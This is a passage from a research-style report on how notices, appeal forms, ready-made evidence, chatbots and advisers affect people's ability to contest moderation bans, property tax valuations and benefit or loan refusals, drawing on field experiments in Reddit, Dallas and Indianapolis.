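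As Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) point out in *AppealMod*, the scenarios were hypothetical and nothing participants wrote could change the result. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a better form when they still lose, but not whether the form helps them win. An organisation shouldn't abandon a form that corrects mistakes just because the people who lost didn't like it any more than the old one.

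The participants' written objections are more useful for designing a notice. Some disputed the decision, while others objected to moderation in general, to the use of automation, or to the platform's inconsistency. A reviewer who can only restore a post or leave it down can't act on most of those objections. Atreja and colleagues also conclude from this experiment that many people don't know what to put in an appeal, and that a structured form could tell them what reviewers will consider.

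*‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examined how users who worked in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education felt about real appeals. It found loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals that left room for discrimination. Context matters especially for these users, since a sex educator's post can resemble something the rules forbid.

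### Asking banned users for more information

AppealMod is a rare field experiment that recorded whose appeals succeeded. Atreja and colleagues built it with volunteer moderators on Reddit, where each community can ban members. The moderators complained that an appeal took seconds to send but far longer to investigate.

The researchers tested the system between April and August 2022 in r/pics, a photo-sharing community with more than 29 million members. They took 880 banned users who had appealed and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. Moderators saw every appeal from the control group immediately. In the other group, a bot first sent each user a form asking what they had done and why, how they might behave differently, and which rule had led to the ban. The form also asked them to pick which of five comments the community should allow. Moderators saw the appeal only if the user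 completed the form, which took a median of 4 minutes 50 seconds.

| | Control | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |
| Granted, as a share of appeals submitted | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Granted, as a share of appeals seen | 11.0% | 32.1% |

Moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in the second group but granted nearly as many as in the first. Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mainly put off people who would have lost anyway. Users who sent abusive messages rarely finished it. Users were more likely to finish it if software trained on 6,543 older appeals predicted from their first message that they had a good chance of winning.

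That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment was too small to show that no sound appeals were lost. The difference of 1.5 percentage points could easily be due to chance. By a standard calculation, the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from 5.5 points fewer successes to 2.5 points more. A drop of 5.5 points would mean that the form halved the number of people who won.

Similar totals could also hide appeals that users lost because of the form. Suppose ten users who would have won gave up at the form, while users' answers on it persuaded moderators to grant four appeals they would otherwise have rejected. The total would fall by only six, the difference the researchers observed. About two-thirds of users whose first message was not abusive, roughly 260 people, abandoned the form. Some may have struggled to write in English, but the researchers collected no information about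 users' backgrounds.

The form also differed from most appeals in this report because moderators used it to judge whether a user had reflected on their behaviour and would follow the rules in future. Many of the successful appeals were therefore probably pardons rather than corrections of mistaken bans. Someone banned by mistake would find it hard to explain how they would behave differently. The software that predicted success was trained to predict which appeals moderators would grant, and those may not have been the ones that deserved to win. Only a fresh review of the bans would show whether the form caused wrongly banned people to lose their appeals.

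In a small trial beforehand, four of 88 ban messages left out the reason. Of the 34 users who completed the form, 11 said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, even though their ban messages gave the reason. The researchers then changed the form to begin by asking users to copy and paste the reason from the message. This is an easy way to make sure that people have read the accusation before they answer it, and an organisation could also ask them to copy in the rule and the disputed passage.

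A better form for people who deny the accusation would ask what the moderator got wrong and what evidence would show it. Leila could answer both questions in two sentences. The form should also let people continue without answering everything, because the questions are meant to help the reviewer, and a person who can't explain herself well may still be innocent.

### Does a more detailed notice help people win?

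No published study seems to link how detailed a removal notice is to how many appeals people file or win. Researchers have mostly studied whether explanations make people behave better afterwards or whether they make moderation seem fairer. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) examined perceived fairness in an online experiment.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. They found that longer explanations were associated with less repeated rule-breaking after routine removals, but could backfire after serious ones. The study counted users as complying if they kept posting and moderators did not keep removing their posts. It would therefore count it as a success if a moderator removed a harmless post by mistake and the user kept posting but never posted anything like it again.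 Moderators also chose what to write in each case, so the wording may not have caused the differences in users' behaviour.

Researchers can't use the DSA's public database to learn which notices help users contest wrong removals, because they can't connect its entries to particular posts or users. Platforms hold the notice, the complaint and the result, so they can test this. A platform could randomly send some users a notice that names only the rule, and others a notice that also marks the exact image or sentence and invites them to add context. As in the bank's trial, an independent panel would check which removals were wrong.

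Facebook could run such a trial quickly. After complaints, it restores about 3.3% of the posts it removes in the EU. Detecting a rise to 3.6% would require about 58,000 removals under each notice, and Facebook removes roughly 130,000 posts a day.

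## Instructions, ready-made evidence and help with filing

Many people who want to appeal never do. In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) surveyed homeowners in Indianapolis about the county's valuations of their homes. Among those who got no help, 35.8% said they would like to appeal, but only 7.1% filed. Studies that measure only the intention to appeal, as the Dublin court study did, may therefore greatly overstate how many people would file.

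An organisation can make filing easier by explaining the steps, preparing the evidence or putting people in touch with an adviser. The best evidence on such help comes from property tax, because local governments often use statistical models to value homes and record who appealed and who won.

### How a homeowner protests in Dallas

Each year the Dallas Central Appraisal District estimates what every home in Dallas County, Texas, would sell for. Inspecting them all would cost too much, so the district uses statistical models and data such as recent sales. Each owner's tax depends on the estimate. In 2020 the average household expected to pay about $5,900, or 2% of its home's value.

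An owner who thinks the district has valued her house too high has a month to protest. She fills in a form online or on paper and ticks a reason. She can also enter her own "opinion of value" with evidence, usually the price of a similar house that sold for less. The district may then offer her a lower value by phone or email. If they can't agree, a review board hears the case.

Nathan and colleagues found that 8.4% of households filed their own protests in 2020 and about as many hired an agent. Roughly 70% of the self-filed protests succeeded, and each success saved the owner an average of $485 in the first year.

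### A letter with the argument already written

In May 2020 the researchers sent letters to 50,394 households, chosen at random from 78,462 that had not yet protested. Some got a basic letter with a link to a website that had instructions and screenshots for each step of the form.

The others got the same letter plus an argument they could copy. The researchers' software had searched for a similar house nearby that recently sold for 5% to 20% less than the district's value for the recipient's home. The letter showed where to enter that price on the form, along with a short handwritten note. In the sample letter, the note describes a house 0.2 miles away with the same number of bedrooms that sold for $160,000. Recipients also learned that they didn't need an agent and that missing a hearing carried no penalty.

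The basic letter raised the share of households that protested by 1.79 percentage points, and the letter with the ready-made argument raised it by 3.51 points. The table shows how those protests ended.

| | No letter | Instructions and argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that protested | 8.67% | 12.18% | 3.51 points |
| Households that won a reduction | 6.76% | 9.38% | 2.62 points |
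| Share of protests that won | 78% | 77% | 75% of the added protests |

One more protest succeeded for about every 38 of these letters sent. People who protested because of the letter won almost as often as people who protested without one, so the letter did not lead to many hopeless cases. These figures come from the May 2022 working paper. Nathan and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.

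The letters seem to have done more than remind people of the deadline, since the basic letter worked about as well for owners who had just received an official notice from the district as for those who hadn't. Many people also copied the suggested figure. Among owners who protested online without getting a letter, about 3% entered a value almost identical to the one the researchers would have suggested. The ready-made argument raised that share by 15 percentage points.

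The success rate was high partly because the researchers mostly included households for which their software could find a cheaper sale, so nearly everyone in the trial had something to argue. If the district sent the same instructions to every owner, more of the extra protests might fail.

### What an appeal costs when it is free

Filing a protest in Dallas is free, but filling in the form takes time, and many people dislike paperwork or don't know how to start. Nathan and colleagues estimated this burden in dollars by comparing the effect of their letter with the effect of money.

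They used a Texas rule that caps increases in the taxable value of an owner's main home at 10% a year. If the district values a house at $10,000 above the limit, the owner still pays tax only on the limited amount, so the first $10,000 of any reduction saves her nothing that year. Among homes close to the limit, each extra $10,000 above it reduced the possible saving by $209 and the share of owners who protested by 4.5 percentage points. Each $100 drop in the possible saving therefore reduced the share who protested by about 2.14 points.

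The researchers estimated that only 70% of their letters reached someone who opened them. Among people who opened theirs, the ready-made argument would have raised protests by 4.98 points. To get the same increase with money, the savings would have to rise by

4.98 / 2.14 × $100 ≈ $232

So the average owner behaves as if filing costs at least $232. The true cost is probably higher, because people who got the letter still had to file the form and perhaps negotiate. This rough calculation assumes that owners think only about this year's tax, and that those persuaded by the letter care about money as much as those whose homes are near the limit. But the estimate is similar to what one agent charged to do the work, which was $139 for homes worth less than $200,000 and $305 for homes worth up to $500,000.

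An appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of winning multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost. If an appeal costs $232, the gain must be above $331 when the chance of winning is 70%, and above $773 when it is 30%. An organisation that makes many small mistakes may therefore see few appeals, even if everyone affected knows about them. It should correct small mistakes as soon as someone points them out, without requiring an appeal.

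### Which facts change people's minds

Later trials in Dallas tested whether other information would lead people to protest. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) surveyed 3,681 homeowners in 2022 for *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?* and gave each a random selection from these three facts: how much owners of similar homes could expect to save, how many of those owners had appealed the year before, and how many of the richest 1% had.

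Owners who came to expect another $100 in savings were 1.3 percentage points more likely to appeal. This response to money is weaker than the one near the tax limit, and using it in the calculation above would raise the estimated cost of filing from $232 to about $380. Learning how many other people appealed made no detectable difference, although 76% of the 84 experts the researchers consulted had predicted that the figure for similar homes would matter. A sentence such as "many people in your position appeal" may therefore not be worth including in a notice. But the survey respondents were unusually keen to appeal. Even among those who received none of the facts, 45.5% appealed, and someone who had never considered appealing might react differently.

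Some information changes how many people appeal without helping them judge whether they have a case. About half of the letters in the 2020 trial also included the county's average tax rate, which has no bearing on whether the district has overvalued a particular house. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2024) estimate in *Paying Your Fair Share* that believing the average rate was 0.1 percentage points higher made a household 2.75 percentage points less likely to appeal. People apparently minded their own tax less when they thought others were paying their share.

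How the government spends the money has no bearing on that either, but it also affects appeals. *Where Do My Tax Dollars Go?* (Giaccobasso, Nathan and colleagues, 2022) studied what people believe about the share of property tax that goes to schools. After people learned the true share, appeals fell among parents with children at school and rose among other households, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Property Taxes to Fund Schools*.

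An organisation could use this kind of information to reduce appeals without saying anything false. For example, a bank might mention in its refusal letters how many other applicants it has refused, or how much it lends to local charities.

### More appeals, but not always more wins

The Indianapolis trial went further than the Dallas letters by giving people a completed form. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon invited 80,000 homeowners in 2022 and another 80,000 in 2023 to take a survey, and 1,844 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups:

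- The control group got no help beyond a reminder that appeals exist.
- The information group learned that 73% of appeals in the county succeeded and that a successful one reduced the tax by 22% on average.
- The aid group also chose one of five cheaper homes as evidence, and got a completed form and instructions for submitting it.
- The insurance group got all this and a one-in-four chance of a guarantee. If the guaranteed owners appealed and saved less than $75, the researchers paid the difference.

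The rates below are rough calculations from the paper's estimates. "Minority" here means Black or Hispanic.

| Group | Minority homeowners who appealed | Other homeowners who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6% | 7% |
| Information | 8% | 13% |
| Aid | 36% | 41% |
| Insurance | 50% | 40% |

A completed form had a far larger effect than the Dallas letters, though the people who got it had already chosen to take a survey about their property tax. The form seems to have helped minority homeowners act on an existing wish to appeal. They were more likely than other homeowners to say they would like to appeal, but only 40% had known before the survey that they could, compared with 64% of the others.

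The guarantee made a difference only to minority homeowners. Holz and colleagues think this is because many of these homeowners expected the county to treat them unfairly. The county's average success rate would not reassure them much, but the researchers would pay them whatever the county decided. The researchers found no sign that differences in home values, education, knowledge of appeals or attitudes to risk explained the result.

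By March 2023, non-minority homeowners who had received the form were about twice as likely to have won a reduction as those in the control group. The researchers found no increase in successful appeals among minority homeowners. They also found a clear increase among men but not among women. The groups had chosen broadly similar homes as evidence, so the researchers conclude that the county's assessors probably discriminate.

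That may be right, but these results are weak evidence for it. Only the 2022 participants had time to get a result, and the county had decided only about a third of their appeals. If minority homeowners made up the same share of that year's participants as of the whole sample, there were about 40 of them in each group. Around 14 in the aid group would have appealed, and perhaps five of those would have received a decision. With so few cases, the researchers could easily have missed a real increase. Finding a clear effect for one set of homeowners and an unclear effect for another also doesn't establish that the effects differ.

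An experiment with the officials supports their suspicion. Researchers emailed county assessors in several states, posing as homeowners who wanted help with an appeal, and used first names that suggested a race and gender. Assessors were less likely to answer people with minority names, and 10% less likely to answer women than men. When the email mentioned evidence that the valuation was too high, the gender gap shrank by about 70%, but the racial gap did not shrink. The experiment measured only replies to emails, so it can't show how assessors decide appeals.

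If help with filing increases wins only for some groups, it could make an unfair system worse. Equitable Growth's *Misvaluations in local property tax assessments cause the tax burden to fall* reports that minority homeowners in the United States already pay a property tax rate 10% to 13% higher than others in the same tax area. An organisation that offers help should therefore publish how many people in each group file and how many win. It could also remove names from appeals before anyone decides them.

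### What a chatbot added

Instructions and a ready-made argument don't help much if a person can't tell whether the argument suits her case. An adviser could tell her, and perhaps an AI model could too.

In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 645 households in Dallas. All could use a website with information about their property, filing instructions and evidence for an appeal. Half, chosen at random, also got a chatbot on the site, and 78% of those started a conversation with it. Of the households with the chatbot, 50.5% appealed without an agent, compared with 41.4% of those without it.

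The gain of 9.1 points came on top of everything the Dallas letters had offered. The researchers think the chatbot mainly helped people use their judgement. A summary of *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* on progress.org gives the example of working out which nearby sales best supported a household's case. People with the chatbot spent an average of 17.3 minutes on the site, against 12.1 for those without it, and they more often uploaded their own evidence instead of relying on the report the site had prepared.

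The researchers sent out 45,200 postcards, and only a small, probably motivated minority took part. The chatbot had a smaller effect for people with less education, people with cheaper homes and members of racial or ethnic minorities. The estimates for these groups are imprecise but consistent in direction. A likely reason is that a chatbot is most useful to someone who knows what to ask and can judge the answer. A chatbot that began by asking questions, such as "Does your house need any major repairs?", might narrow the gap, though this would need testing.

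These results measure only whether households filed appeals. *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), the plan registered before the trial, lists whether appeals succeed as a secondary outcome. The trial was probably too small to show whether the chatbot helped more households get a reduction. If three-quarters of appeals in both groups succeeded, about 31% of households would get a reduction without the chatbot and 38% with it. The researchers would have needed about 750 households in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and they had just over 320.

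Many people will use a chatbot whether or not an organisation provides one. The progress.org summary mentions a survey in which 40% of Texas homeowners who had appealed without an agent said they had used a general AI tool such as ChatGPT. Such a tool can draft a polite letter for Aisha, but it can't find the wrong income in her file unless she can give it the bank's record. A chatbot run by the bank could look up the record itself. But the bank might prefer her not to appeal, so someone independent should check what advice the chatbot gives to people who were wrongly refused.

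### Why property tax is an easy case

Several things make it easier to win a property tax protest than to overturn the refusal of a loan or benefit. A Dallas homeowner can protest for free, and at worst her tax stays the same. She knows her house better than the appraisal district does. The prices of other houses are easy to look up, so a stranger with the right software can write her argument.

The value of a house is also uncertain enough that both sides can compromise. Property websites such as Zillow and Redfin often give quite different estimates for the same home. In 2020 the district settled 44% of the protests informally. When it lowers a value from $310,000 to $300,000, it may have accepted that the original figure was wrong or decided that the difference wasn't worth a hearing.

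Owners sometimes protest for reasons other than thinking the valuation is wrong. When researchers asked people in the 2020 trial why they would or wouldn't protest, 55.9% mentioned that their taxes were too high. Some owners protested even though the district had valued their homes below Redfin's estimate. The 75% success rate among the added protests therefore doesn't show how many reductions corrected a mistake, or how many owners of overvalued homes still paid too much. To estimate this, researchers could check whether, for homes that sold within a few months of the valuation, protests moved the values closer to the sale prices.

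A bank or a benefits agency can prepare most of an appeal, but it can't copy the Dallas letter exactly because the evidence that would win is usually in the affected person's own papers. Aisha's bank could enclose a form that already reads: "You recorded my monthly income before tax as $2,400. The correct figure is ____. I enclose ____." She would need to write one number and attach two payslips. The bank knows which figure it used and which documents it accepts, so preparing the form would take little work.

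The form should ask only for what the reviewer needs. On Reddit, a form that took about five minutes stopped most banned users from continuing, and one that long could also put off people with a good case.

The Dallas trial gives some reason to expect that such a form would lead to more successful challenges. It can't show how many more, because Aisha has much more at stake than a few hundred dollars. Someone who has lost a mortgage may file without encouragement, so the form would mainly improve what she sends. A tenant who depends on an agency for her rent also has a lot at stake, but she may be afraid to challenge the agency.

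### When a form is not enough

Karusala and colleagues interviewed 44 people about housing assistance in cities in the north-eastern United States and villages in southern India. They spoke to applicants, programme staff, and the lawyers, social workers and charity workers who helped people apply. The study involved no algorithms, because the researchers wanted to know how people deal with a refusal before officials bring in automated systems.

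*Contestability on the Margins*, a summary by the research group Harvard CRCS, reports that applicants needed an explanation of the refusal but often couldn't act on it. Some were afraid to challenge the people they depended on for housing. Others didn't know the law well enough to turn the explanation into an argument. For example, a woman might learn that the agency refused her because of an old debt but not know that the rules make allowances for debts an ex-husband ran up.

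Human review did not solve the problem either, because applicants had much less power than the officials they had to persuade. Some couldn't speak in a way officials found convincing. In India, where this gap was especially wide, officials might ignore them, and an appeal form doesn't help if nobody reads the appeal. The guarantee in Indianapolis suggests a similar obstacle, because it persuaded people who had not been persuaded by information about their chances.

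Having a person who stayed with the applicant throughout did help. The researchers call this "accompaniment", a term they take from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer. The social workers, lawyers and charity workers calmed people's fears, helped them build an effective appeal and pressed officials to respond. In India, charity workers went door to door looking for people who needed help, while in the American cities many applicants didn't know whom to call.

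These interview accounts explain how helpers make a difference, but they don't measure how many more people win. *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn, 1989) estimated that a skilled representative raised a person's chance of winning a British social security appeal from 30% to 48%. The estimate accounts for observed differences between cases, but advisers may choose stronger cases in ways the records don't show.

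James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak avoided that problem in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012) by randomly deciding which people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts would get an offer of help from Harvard law students. The offer made no clear difference to who won, and it slowed the cases down. This doesn't show that representation is useless, because everyone in the trial had already contacted the students for help, most people in both groups won, and those who got no offer could look for help elsewhere. The people in the housing study who were too frightened to appeal, or didn't know whom to ask, would never have entered such a trial.

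Together, these studies suggest that an adviser matters most before the hearing, when people decide whether to appeal and what to say.

Harvard CRCS suggests that agencies ask applicants whether they would like someone to contact them, instead of only printing a phone number. A refusal letter could include a box to tick: "Please ask the advice centre to call me." The agency would need the person's consent to send the adviser her file, including the recorded data and the rule the agency applied. The agency should also involve advisers when it designs or changes a system. Otherwise, an adviser who knew how an official used to decide cases may know no more about the new software than her clients do. More referrals would also mean more work for advice centres, which would need funding.

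Some of the programmes avoided unnecessary refusals by asking for information earlier. In the United States, applicants with a criminal record had a right to explain their circumstances before the agency refused them. In India, officials could consider someone for another plot of land if the one she had asked for was unavailable. An automated system could similarly ask for more information whenever a case is close to its threshold. That wouldn't have caught Aisha's mistyped income, which put her debt ratio far above the bank's limit.

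An agency could test the tick box by printing it on a random half of its refusal letters and an ordinary phone number on the rest. It should count the wrong refusals corrected under each version, with a separate count for people who have never appealed before.
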